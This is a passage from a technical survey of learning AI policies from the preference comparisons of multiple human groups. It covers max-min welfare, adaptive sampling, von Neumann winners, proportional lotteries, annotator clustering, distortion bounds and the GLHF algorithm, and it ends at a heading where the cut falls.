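In a related problem called multi-distribution learning, choosing groups during sampling saves a great deal. Each of $k$ groups has its own distribution of labeled examples, and the learner wants one model whose loss for the worst-off group is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of models, a measure of its richness that plays a role similar to the number of features. A learner who fixes equal sample sizes in advance needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each group, or $dk/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that an adaptive learner needs only about

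$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. For $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 102,000 examples instead of 2 million.

Their algorithm treats learning as a game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the adversary puts more weight on groups for which the current model does badly, and the learner fits the next model to the weighted mixture of groups. The final output is a rule that chooses at random among the models from all rounds. Roughly, the learner needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total to learn from the mixtures and $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per group to check the losses. Zhang and colleagues show that some problems again require about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples if the output must be a single deterministic model from the class.

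Several of the proof's assumptions also hold for max-min welfare with comparisons. The objective depends on the worst-off group, a developer can often choose which group to recruit from, and policies can be randomized. But the proof also requires that the learner can compute every model's loss on every example, which it cannot do from comparisons.

Mixing the groups also causes an error because pooled comparisons average the groups' choice probabilities rather than their rewards. Suppose one group prefers A to B by 4 and two other groups prefer B to A by 1.5. A has the higher average reward by 0.33, yet it wins only 45% of the pooled comparisons. Estimating each group's reward separately avoids this error but again requires $dk/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

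The theorem applies directly to predicting every group's choices with one shared model. But if two groups have opposite preferences, no shared model can predict both groups' choices better than a coin flip.

Buying comparisons in stages can still save money under max-min welfare. The earlier argument that every group must supply enough data for the full accuracy target applies to data collected in advance. Suppose 400 comparisons from each of 20 groups are enough to show that 17 of them are clearly better off than the other three under every policy still being considered. If those three groups need 10,000 comparisons each in all, the total is 36,800 instead of 200,000.

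*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* notes that, to achieve this saving, all the algorithms with the optimal rate need a number of rounds that grows at least as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

This 2025 paper also shows that without adaptive sampling, which requires those rounds, the learner needs at least about $dk/\varepsilon$ examples even when some model makes no errors. A computer can draw samples in thousands of rounds, but with human annotators each round may take days.

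### Turning a welfare target into weighted averages

A learner that collects data in rounds can also choose which responses to show. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) gives an algorithm for this that only has to maximize weighted sums of rewards. Each reward measures one objective, such as harmlessness or humor. Each group combines the objectives in a power mean with its own weights and exponent $p$, and its target set contains every list of objective values for which this mean is at least the group's threshold $c$. The algorithm seeks a policy whose objective values lie in every group's target set or, if that is impossible, as close as possible to the intersection of these sets.

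At each step, the algorithm finds the point in the intersection that is nearest to the average of the value lists so far. The direction from the average to that point gives the weights for the next sum of rewards. The algorithm finds the best policy for this sum, includes that policy's values in the average, and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all steps.

For example, let the two objectives be the rewards of groups 1 and 2, and let the target set require at least 1/2 for each. Answer A gives (1, 0) and answer C gives (0, 1). If the first policy always answers A, the nearest point of the target set is (1, 1/2), and the direction is (0, 1). The next policy therefore maximizes group 2's reward by always answering C. The average of the two policies' rewards is (1/2, 1/2), which meets the target.

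In the online version, the current policy generates two responses in each round. Every group names the objective on which the two responses differ most and picks the better response on that objective. The algorithm estimates each group's weights from how often the group names each objective. Unlike a pessimistic offline learner, the algorithm favors responses that might have high rewards, because new answers from the groups can correct a mistake.

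After $T$ rounds, the policy's distance from the intersection exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Xiong and Singh also consider a power mean of the squared distances to the separate target sets, with an exponent $q\ge1$ that puts more weight on the groups furthest from their targets. The bound then shrinks at the rate $T^{-1/(2q)}$. Halving it takes 4 times as many rounds at $q=1$, 16 times at $q=2$ and 1,024 times at $q=5$, so the guarantee weakens as the worst-served groups get more weight. The slowdown probably comes from the proof, because for every $q$ the square root of this power mean is a convex function that changes no faster than the policy's values do, and standard methods minimize such functions at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

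The constant can be huge because it grows at least as fast as some power of $e^{1/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At $\eta=0.1$, $e^{1/\eta}$ is already about 22,000. The constant also grows as a group's exponent $p$ approaches zero, so the theorem does not cover groups that combine objectives by a geometric mean.

A small distance does not always mean high welfare, because the result depends on the thresholds. For max-min welfare over $K$ objectives, let $c^\star$ be the highest achievable minimum. The policy closest to the target set has a minimum of at least

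$$c^\star - (\sqrt K+1)\,|c-c^\star|.$$

With two objectives and a threshold that is off by 0.1, the possible loss is 0.24. A developer who sets the threshold too low may get a policy that meets it but does not improve beyond it.

Xiong and Singh ran their experiments with the offline version, which came closer to the joint target than a max-min baseline in seven of ten settings with two simulated groups. These experiments do not show how many rounds the online version needs. Every group answers in every round of the online version, so a developer with a limited budget would still need a separate rule for choosing which groups to ask.

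## Guarantees when no reward function fits the preferences

All the welfare guarantees so far rely on group values, but a group has a value only if some reward function describes its answers, and some groups' answers don't fit any reward function.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a third of a group's members rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Each member is consistent, but the group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two to one. A reward function would have to satisfy $R(X) > R(Y) > R(Z) > R(X)$, which is impossible. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal and predict a 50% preference rate for every pair, however many comparisons there are. Without a reward function, $V_m$ and any welfare function built on it are undefined.

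Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, such as majorities preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It is harder for a reward function to also match the percentage of people who prefer each option. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires X to beat Z 88% of the time.

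They also prove that when at least three people rank many responses at random, a cycle is almost certain. Their model allows some rankings to be more likely than others, but only within fixed bounds, so no ranking can become common when there are many responses. Cycles should be less common where people broadly agree, for instance that gibberish is worse than a clear answer.

### The von Neumann winner

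For this case, Zhong and colleagues drop rewards and work with the choice probabilities themselves. At a given prompt, group $m$'s preference matrix has the entries

$$N_m(a,a') = 2\,P_m(a \text{ preferred to } a') - 1.$$

Each entry is the margin by which $a$ beats $a'$. It is 0.2 if $a$ wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, and swapping $a$ and $a'$ reverses the sign. The averaged matrix $N$ weights every group equally.

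A lottery $p$ picks response $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and its average margin over another lottery $q$ is $p^\top N q$. The von Neumann winner is the lottery with the best worst case:

$$p^\star = \arg\max_p\,\min_q\; p^\top N q.$$

An opponent can always tie by copying $p$, so no lottery can guarantee a positive margin. The von Neumann winner guarantees zero, so no other lottery beats it on average. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. If none does and there are no ties, the lottery mixes at least three responses.

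For example, suppose nine groups always answer according to a fixed ranking. Four rank the responses X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Six groups prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, so the averaged margin is 1/3. The full matrix is:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1/3 | −1/9 |
| Y | −1/3 | 0 | 5/9 |
| Z | 1/9 | −5/9 | 0 |

In a three-response cycle, the lottery must tie with each response, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here X gets 5/9, Y gets 1/9 and Z gets 3/9. Against Y, the lottery's gain from X, $\frac59\cdot\frac13$, equals its loss from Z, $\frac39\cdot\frac59$.

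A single reward fitted to the pooled answers gives a different result. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that if data are unlimited and each response's reward can take any value, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, as the Borda voting rule does. X and Y each have an average win rate of 5/9 against the other two responses, so they tie, although six of the nine groups prefer X to Y.

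### The pessimistic matrix game

In practice, the learner has to estimate the matrix. The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues has three steps for each prompt:

1. For each group and each pair of responses, compute wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. Use zero if the group never compared the pair. Then average over groups with equal weight, whatever their counts.
2. From each margin between two different responses, subtract the error term
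$$E(a,a') = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4MSA^2/\delta)}{\max\{1,\;\min_m n_m(a,a')\}}}.$$
3. Find the lottery with the best worst case in the resulting matrix, which is a linear program.

Here $S$ is the number of prompts, $A$ is the number of responses, and $n_m(a,a')$ is the number of times group $m$ compared $a$ with $a'$ at that prompt.

The group with the fewest comparisons of a pair determines the error term for all groups. Like the smallest-count rule for rewards, this is too cautious for an average, especially when a group has never compared the pair. With 100 groups, three responses and $\delta = 0.05$, one such group can shift the averaged margin by at most 0.01. The error term is then at least 4.7, even though no margin can exceed 1.

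With probability at least $1-\delta$, no lottery beats the learned one at any prompt by an average margin of more than

$$\varepsilon = 8A\,\log\!\Big(\frac{4MSA^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{n}}.$$

Each group supplies $n$ comparisons. A margin of $\varepsilon$ means that a competing lottery wins at most $50\% + \varepsilon/2$ of the time. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ again measures gaps in the data. If the true von Neumann winner faced some opponent, a given pair would come up at a given prompt with some frequency. $C^\star$ is the largest ratio, over all prompts, pairs and opponents, of that frequency to the frequency with which the prompt and pair appear together in the dataset.

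The numbers of groups and prompts appear only inside the logarithm, but $C^\star$ can also depend on the number of prompts. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, $C^\star$ is at least 1,000. It can also grow with the number of responses, $A$, and is proportional to $A(A-1)$ if one response beats all others and the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. The number of comparisons needed for a fixed $\varepsilon$ then grows roughly as $A^4$, and going from 3 to 10 responses multiplies it by more than 160.

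Part of this growth comes from the proof, which sums errors over all $A^2$ pairs that two lotteries can produce. An opponent does no better by mixing responses than by always choosing its best reply, so only the pairs involving that reply matter. Summing over only those pairs reduces the factor $A$ in the bound to $\sqrt A$. The theorem is still useful only for short lists of candidate responses, because it does not use data about one response to learn about others.

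Ma and colleagues offer an alternative for data that compare only a few candidates per prompt. They study a choice between AI systems rather than responses. Their method predicts the missing margins from the prompt, uses the observed answers to correct the predictions, and trains a model that outputs a lottery for each prompt. After this correction, prediction errors affect the result only through higher-order terms, such as products of two errors. The method assumes that every comparison has some chance of appearing in the data, so it cannot compensate for pairs that nobody was shown.

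### Responses that every group would replace

A sensible policy should rarely choose $b$ if no group prefers $b$ to $a$ and at least one group strictly prefers $a$. Zhong and colleagues prove this under a transitivity condition, which requires that whenever a group weakly prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well as the second against every third response.

The proof moves all of $b$'s probability to $a$. Under the transitivity condition, the new lottery beats the learned lottery $\hat p$ by at least $\hat p(b)^2 N(a,b)$. The main theorem limits that margin to $\varepsilon$, so

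$$\hat p(b) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{N(a,b)}}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, this bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound is weak when the groups barely prefer $a$. It also requires the preference to be strict. The proof assumes this, but the paper's definition of a dominated response omits it. Under that definition, two identical responses dominate each other, and a lottery over just those two cannot give both a low probability.

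Without transitivity, the result is false. If every group always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each response is dominated by another. The von Neumann winner gives each a probability of 1/3, and no lottery could give all three a small probability. Groups that follow the Bradley–Terry model satisfy transitivity, but the group with three factions does not.

### Two groups with unequal counts

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on one prompt, three responses and two simulated groups. Group 1 supplied $n$ comparisons and group 2 supplied $2n$, with $n$ between 400 and 4,000, and they repeated each setting 500 times. The first response is best when the groups have equal weight, but it beats the second by only 0.021. Pooling the comparisons gives group 2 double weight, which puts the second response ahead. A learner that pools them therefore learns a policy with a loss of 0.021, however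 large $n$ is. They report that their algorithm's loss falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

The formulas imply that the loss falls very slowly. If the estimated margins equal the true ones, the algorithm picks the first response 53% of the time at $n = 400$ and 60% at $n = 4{,}000$, and otherwise picks the second. Its loss falls only from 0.0098 to 0.0084, and it does not settle on the first response until $n$ reaches about 99,000. This happens because the error term lowers every margin between different responses but leaves the margin between a response and itself at zero. Ties then score better relative to other comparisons, so the algorithm spreads its probability across responses to make ties more likely.

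Solving the averaged matrix without the error term would give expected losses of about 0.007 and 0.002. Pessimism helps little here because the data cover all pairs equally. Zhong and colleagues also found that half the error term would have kept all the lower limits valid in at least 99.4% of repetitions.

The theoretical bound is far looser than either calculation. At $n = 4{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 9 million comparisons from group 1.

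### What the lottery does to welfare

If every group does follow a Bradley–Terry model with equal noise, the von Neumann winner and the utilitarian choice agree for one or two groups. With one group, both are the response with the highest reward. With two groups, let $x$ and $y$ be their reward gaps between the same two responses. Because the logistic function $\sigma$ is symmetric, $\sigma(x) + \sigma(y) \ge 1$ exactly when $x + y \ge 0$, so the response with the higher average reward wins the averaged comparison.

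With three or more groups, the von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest average reward, as in the earlier example of pooling three groups' comparisons. This happens because a group's margin cannot exceed 1, however large its reward gap is. Suppose nine groups prefer Y to X by 0.3 and a tenth prefers X to Y by 5. Each of the nine picks Y 57% of the time, a margin of 0.149, while the tenth almost always picks X. The averaged margin is 0.035 in favor of Y, so the von Neumann winner always answers Y, although X's average reward is 0.23 higher. If the tenth group's gap were 50, the von Neumann winner would still always answer Y, and the loss in average reward would be 4.73.

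Groups with slight preferences answer inconsistently, so they need a large majority to win in this way. With three groups, two can outvote the third no matter how much it loses only if each of the two prefers the winning response by at least about 1.1. If people always picked the response they liked better, a bare majority of groups would be enough, however slight their preferences.

The limit on margins also prevents one badly overestimated reward from deciding the outcome, because no group can contribute more than $1/M$ to an averaged margin. The rule needs no zero point, but it does not protect the worst-off group. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite rewards and a compromise, every averaged margin is zero, so every lottery is a von Neumann winner, including one that always gives group 1 its favorite and group 2 nothing. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless report that von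 Neumann winners have an optimal worst-case guarantee for average welfare, measured by a ratio called distortion.

### Shares of support from pooled comparisons

In the nine-group example, three groups like Y best and two like Z best, but the lottery picks Z three times as often as Y. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. They assume that everyone has a strict ranking and answers comparisons according to it. Their method uses only pooled comparisons, without group labels.

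Pooled comparisons do not determine these shares. Suppose X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each with probability 2/3. These probabilities fit a population in which a third of the people hold each of the rankings XYZ, YXZ and ZXY. They also fit a population in which two thirds hold XYZ and one third hold ZYX. Y is the favorite of a third of the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

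The comparisons do limit the shares. Everyone who ranks response $i$ first picks it in every comparison, so their share $w_i$ cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate,

$$u_i = \min_{j\ne i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j).$$

Kim and colleagues choose response $i$ with probability $\pi_i = u_i/\sum_j u_j$, which guarantees

$$\frac{\pi_i}{w_i} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the ambiguous example, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the policy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Every response gets at least three quarters of its share in either population. In the nine-group example, the limits are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. They sum to 1, so the policy matches the shares exactly.

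With $A$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every response more than $2/A$ of its share for every population. If every comparison is an even split, the comparisons give no reason to favor any response, even though half the people may share one favorite. The policy of Kim and colleagues attains this limit because $u_i + u_j$ is at most 1 for any two responses, so the $u_j$ sum to at most $A/2$.

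They also ensure that the people who favor response $i$ cannot raise its probability above $u_i/(u_i + 1 - w_i)$ by misreporting their rankings. This limit is at most $(1+w_i)/2$, which is 60% when those people make up a fifth of the population ($w_i = 0.2$).

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 51% prefer X to Y, majority rule always selects X, while a proportional policy selects Y 49% of the time. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{h u_i}$ before normalizing. Setting $h = 0$ gives the original policy, and as $h$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest $u_i$. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response has the highest $u_i$.

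The main weakness is that the method assumes people answer without noise, so it treats inconsistent answers as disagreement between people. Suppose everyone prefers X to Y by a reward gap of 1 and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. X then wins 73% of comparisons, so the policy picks Y 27% of the time, although nobody prefers it.

The guarantees also assume the win rates are known. If every estimated win rate is within $e$ of the truth, the guarantee weakens to $\pi_i \ge (w_i - e)/\sum_j \hat u_j$, where $\hat u_j$ is the estimated limit. This gives no guarantee for a response whose share is below $e$. For 20 responses, $e = 0.05$ and failure probability $\delta = 0.05$, a standard bound requires about 1,800 comparisons of each pair, or 340,000 in total.

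Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, using 100,000 comparisons. At $h = 0$, their policy gave every movie at least 49% of its share on average and won 60% of comparisons against a uniformly random choice. Standard RLHF won 78%, and a method that computes the von Neumann winner won 77%, but both gave some movies none of their share.

The results were weaker for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on questions about favorite colors. The proportional version guaranteed each color only 9% of its share. Direct preference optimization guaranteed essentially nothing, but it won 86% of comparisons against the original model, while the proportional version won 62%.

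## When group labels are missing or each person answers once

The guarantees based on group rewards assume that every comparison has a group label and that each group's answers follow a single reward function. Real datasets can break both assumptions. If the labels are missing, the learner has to infer which people have similar preferences, and it has almost no evidence for this when each person answers only once. If people with the same label disagree, the reward that best fits the group's answers may poorly represent what its members want on average.

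### Sorting people by their answers

A learner without labels could simply fit one reward to everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Let $\bar\theta$ be the weights that fit the pooled preferences, $\eta_m$ group $m$'s share of the data, and $D$ a bound on the length of the feature vectors. Then

$$\|\bar\theta - \theta_m\| \;\ge\; \frac{\zeta\,(1-\eta_m)}{4D},$$

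where $\zeta$ measures how distinctive group $m$ is. To compute it, pick another group $j$, take the total variation distance between the preferences of $m$ and $j$, and subtract the largest distance between $j$ and any group other than $m$. With two groups, $\zeta$ is just the distance between them.

The bound is far from tight. Suppose 10% of the data come from people who prefer A to B by 1, and the rest from people who prefer B to A by 1. With $D=1$, the bound is 0.10, but the pooled reward is 0.78 higher for B than for A, so its error on the minority's reward gap is 1.78. The bound is also uninformative if two groups share the unusual preference, because $\zeta$ is then zero or negative for both.

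A second theorem gives a lower bound on the group's loss from this error under the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The bound is proportional to $\zeta(1-\eta_m)$. That can't be right for small differences, because halving a small error in the rewards cuts the loss to about a quarter. A bound proportional to $\zeta^2(1-\eta_m)^2$ would be consistent with the proof sketch, which squares the error.

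To avoid the loss, Chakraborty and colleagues recover the groups with an expectation-maximization algorithm. The learner chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward function for each. It assigns each person to the reward function under which their answers are most probable, refits each function to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Max-min training then uses the fitted rewards. The method doesn't need group labels, but it needs a record of which answers came from the same person.

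In a test of the algorithm, GPT-4 played 60 annotators, half with one written preference and half with another. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. On the same kind of data, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. Across three pairs of preferences, models trained on a single reward at that ten-to-one ratio beat the original model in 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preference. Models given max-min training, which used evenly split data, won 56% to 60%. These rates come from only 50 test prompts, but max-min training did better for all three pairs.

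Annotators who follow written instructions are easy to sort into groups. For a harder case, suppose two hidden groups of equal size have opposite preferences with a reward gap of 1. Members of one group then pick A 73% of the time, and members of the other pick it 27% of the time. Each person answers several of these comparisons independently, and the learner puts people who mostly picked A in one cluster and everyone else in the other. The table shows the results with an unlimited number of people.

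| Answers per person | People in the wrong cluster | Fitted reward gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | unbounded |
| 5 | 12% | 1.18 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.02 |

When each person answers only once, the algorithm puts everyone who picked A in the first cluster, so the fitted gap grows without limit, even if the whole population has the same preference. With five answers each, the gap is still 18% too large because the algorithm assigns people whose answers were unusual by chance to the wrong cluster. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce either error. Splitting each person between the clusters according to the probability of belonging to each would remove the bias with five answers, but not with one.

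### A guarantee for clusters

Park and colleagues analyze a similar method. They first learn features shared by everyone, as described earlier, and then choose $J$ weight vectors and an assignment of people to clusters that together make the answers most probable. Each cluster gets its own policy. If each person supplies $n$ comparisons and there are $r$ shared features, the average loss per person is at most, up to constants and curvature factors,

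$$\Big(\frac{rJ\log(n/r) + \log(J/\delta)}{n} \;+\; b^2 \;+\; \text{error in the shared features}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The term $b$ is the bias from treating different people as alike. It is an average of label discrepancies, each of which compares a person's data with the data of the whole cluster. A reward function assigns an average log-probability to the answers in each dataset, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between these two averages over all reward functions in the model. Adding clusters lowers $b$, since each cluster can be more uniform, but raises the first term, which measures the variance of the estimates. The bias disappears when each person has their own cluster, and using a single cluster is the same as pooling.

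The fourth root makes the guarantee weak. Halving the loss takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for the same authors' method with a separate policy for each person. The bias $b$ must also be very small, since $b = 0.01$ adds 0.1 to the loss.

Another surprise is that the first term contains $n$, the number of comparisons per person, rather than the total number. In this bound, a cluster of a million people therefore has the same variance term as a cluster of ten, even though clustering is supposed to help people who supply little data. With $r=5$, $J=10$ and all constants set to 1, reducing the first term's contribution to 0.1 takes about 7 million comparisons from every person. With linear features and 10,000 people, the bound for separate policies requires about 60,000.

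This gap probably comes more from the proof than from the method. The likelihood bound has to hold for every possible assignment of people to clusters, and it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Converting likelihood into reward error takes another square root. Park and colleagues also do not use pessimism here, because a confidence set would have to allow for every clustering that might be correct. Their theorem instead assumes that the data cover every policy well, not just the best one.

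### When members of a group disagree

People in a correctly labeled group can still have different preferences. Suppose a group of 100 people must choose between responses A and B. Eighteen value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 82 value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The average utility of A is 0.18, more than twice B's average of 0.082.

Suppose each person answers according to a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward gap is $\beta$ times the difference in utility, with $\beta = \log 99 \approx 4.6$. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 then picks the first 99% of the time. The 18 people who care a great deal nearly always pick A, and the 82 who barely care pick B 61% of the time. Together they pick B in 50.4% of comparisons. A learner that fits one reward to this group scores B slightly above A, and more data makes that ranking more certain.

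As in the earlier example with ten groups, the logistic curve flattens at large utility gaps, so a gap ten times as large moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency in the Borda rule, which reward fitting follows when people disagree. The rule favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people strongly want.

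This affects every earlier guarantee that relies on group values, because those guarantees bound the error in the group's fitted reward. In this example, the fitted reward gap converges to 0.02 in favor of B, while the members' average reward gap is 0.45 in favor of A. A developer could meet the max-min target exactly on the fitted rewards and still give the worst-off group the response that is worse for its members on average.

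Asking each person several times would reveal the problem. If answers are independent, about 30% of people would pick A both times when asked twice, compared with only about 25% in a population where everyone was close to indifferent. With one answer per person, the two populations produce identical data.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a learner can lose in this way. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same $\beta$. The distortion of a method is

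$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}},$$

as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy eventually. The ratio is meaningful only if a utility of 0 means the same for everyone, an assumption that comparisons cannot check.

If each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

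$$F(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

when there are many responses to choose from. This factor is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.34 at $\beta=\log 99$, and for large $\beta$ it grows like $\beta/2$. More consistent answers therefore make the problem worse, because an almost certain choice contains little information about how much the person cares.

The proof extends the example with 18 and 82 people to ten responses, one of which is special. A minority values the special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. If the minority makes up 18.7% of the population, every pair of responses splits the population exactly evenly, whichever response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, but a learner can only guess which one is special. Its guess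 is right one time in ten, so the ratio is 2.04. With more responses and a majority with even weaker preferences, the ratio approaches 2.34.

When people answer two or more times, the bound still applies to any rule that, when one response loses to all the others, picks that response with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Most standard voting rules meet this condition. The bound might not apply to a rule that uses patterns across one person's answers.

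The von Neumann winner achieves the factor $F(\beta)$ exactly, even when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Standard RLHF can do worse. Its distortion is at most $F(\beta)^2$ (5.5 at $\beta = \log 99$) without that restriction, but can grow exponentially in $\beta$ with it.

The following case, based on their proof, shows how. Suppose 96% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 4% value only B, at 1. The reference policy almost never answers C, and the new policy must stay close enough to it that the choice is effectively between A and B. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, because the 4% almost always pick B over C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, and RLHF chooses B, although the average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for B, a factor of 5.3. In direct comparisons,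 A would beat B 70% of the time, and the von Neumann winner uses those comparisons.

The problem comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the policy can give. Oko and colleagues (2026) studied RLHF when both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy and the learner caps the fitted rewards. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, they found that the distortion then grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for the von Neumann winner.

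### One comparison per person, many overlapping groups

A guarantee for the whole population can still allow large losses for part of it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* (Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth, October 2026) extends the analysis to $K$ groups named in advance. A person may belong to several groups, such as parents and coffee experts. The learner sees the group memberships of $T$ people and gets one comparison from each. The policy can also use the memberships, so it can give different groups different lotteries over the responses.

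If no one belonged to more than one group, the learner could compute a von Neumann winner for each group separately. But a parent who is also a coffee expert belongs to two groups and needs a single lottery. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of memberships would split the data into as many as $2^K$ parts.

Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps one lottery and one weight for each group:

1. When a person arrives, it mixes the lotteries of that person's groups according to their weights.
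2. It asks the person to compare two responses. In the active version, it draws one from the mixture and the other uniformly from the remaining responses.
3. In each of the person's groups, it shifts the lottery toward the winner and away from the loser.
4. It raises the weight of groups whose own lottery would have done better than the mixture on this comparison, and lowers the weight of those whose lottery would have done worse.

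The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every group $k$ at once, no fixed lottery close enough to the reference beats this policy among the group's members by an average margin of more than

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp_k}} + \frac{8RH}{Tp_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the group's share of the population. For $m$ responses, $R$ is $m-1$ in the active version and $m(m-1)/2$ if the learner asks about random pairs. $H$ is the allowed divergence $\tau$ from the reference, plus terms that grow as $\log(K/\delta)$ and, very slowly, with $T$. So for a fixed list of responses, the error is of order $\sqrt{\log K/(Tp_k)}$.

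The number of people needed depends much more on the size of a group than on the number of groups. With four responses, six groups, $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, a margin of 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population requires about 1.9 million people. Halving the group's size doubles this requirement, as does increasing the number of groups from six to 600.

### From margins to welfare

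The guarantee so far concerns who wins comparisons. It holds for any pattern of answers, but a statement about utility again needs the Bradley–Terry model for each person. If two responses differ in utility by $x$, the better one wins by a margin of

$$f(x) = 2\sigma(\beta x) - 1.$$

Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ this curve bends downward. It therefore lies above its chord, the straight line joining its two endpoints, and below its tangent at zero. With $\mu = f(1) = (e^\beta-1)/(e^\beta+1)$, this means

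$$\mu x \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}x.$$

Now let a person value the policy's response at $u$ and a competing response at $v$. If $u \ge v$, the tangent gives $f(u-v) \le \frac\beta2(u-v)$. If $u<v$, the policy's response loses by at least the chord, so $f(u-v) \le -\mu(v-u)$. Since $\mu \le \beta/2$, both cases imply

$$f(u-v) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}u - \mu v.$$

The right side is linear in the utilities, so we can average it over everyone in group $k$. Let $W_k$ be the group's average utility under the policy and $W_k^\star$ its average utility under the best fixed lottery for that group. That lottery beats the policy by at most $\varepsilon_k$, so

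$$-\varepsilon_k \;\le\; \frac\beta2 W_k - \mu W_k^\star, \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_k \;\ge\; \frac{W_k^\star}{F(\beta)} - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}.$$

As the number of people grows, every group gets at least a fraction $1/F(\beta)$ of the highest welfare it could get. This fraction is 92% at $\beta=1$ and 43% at $\beta=\log 99$. The same fraction applies to the whole population, and no method can guarantee a larger one when group membership gives no information about preferences.

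Useful groups do better. Let $G_k$ be the average utility that members would get if each received a personal favorite, minus $W_k^\star$. Applying the same inequality to how far each response falls short of the person's favorite gives

$$W_k \;\ge\; W_k^\star - \frac{\varepsilon_k}{\mu} - \big(F(\beta)-1\big)G_k.$$

If all members share a favorite and the policy may always give it, $G_k$ is zero and the loss vanishes as the data grows. Approximate agreement also helps. At $\beta=\log 99$, a group with $W_k^\star = 0.8$ and $G_k=0.05$ gets at least 0.73 in the large-data limit, while the general factor guarantees only 0.34. The constraint on how far the policy may move from the reference also increases $G_k$, so a large value does not always mean that members disagree.

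GLHF gives different groups different lotteries, so it does not help when everyone must get the same response. If half the population values only A and the other half only B, it can give each half its favorite, and the average utility is then twice that of any fixed lottery. The guarantee compares each group's result with the best lottery for that group. If that lottery is worth only 0.2 to a group, the group's guarantee is relative to 0.2, however well other groups do, so the theorem does not show that GLHF maximizes the welfare of the worst-off group. The guarantee also covers only the average member of each named group, so a subgroup that nobody named can still do badly.

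### A test with coffee

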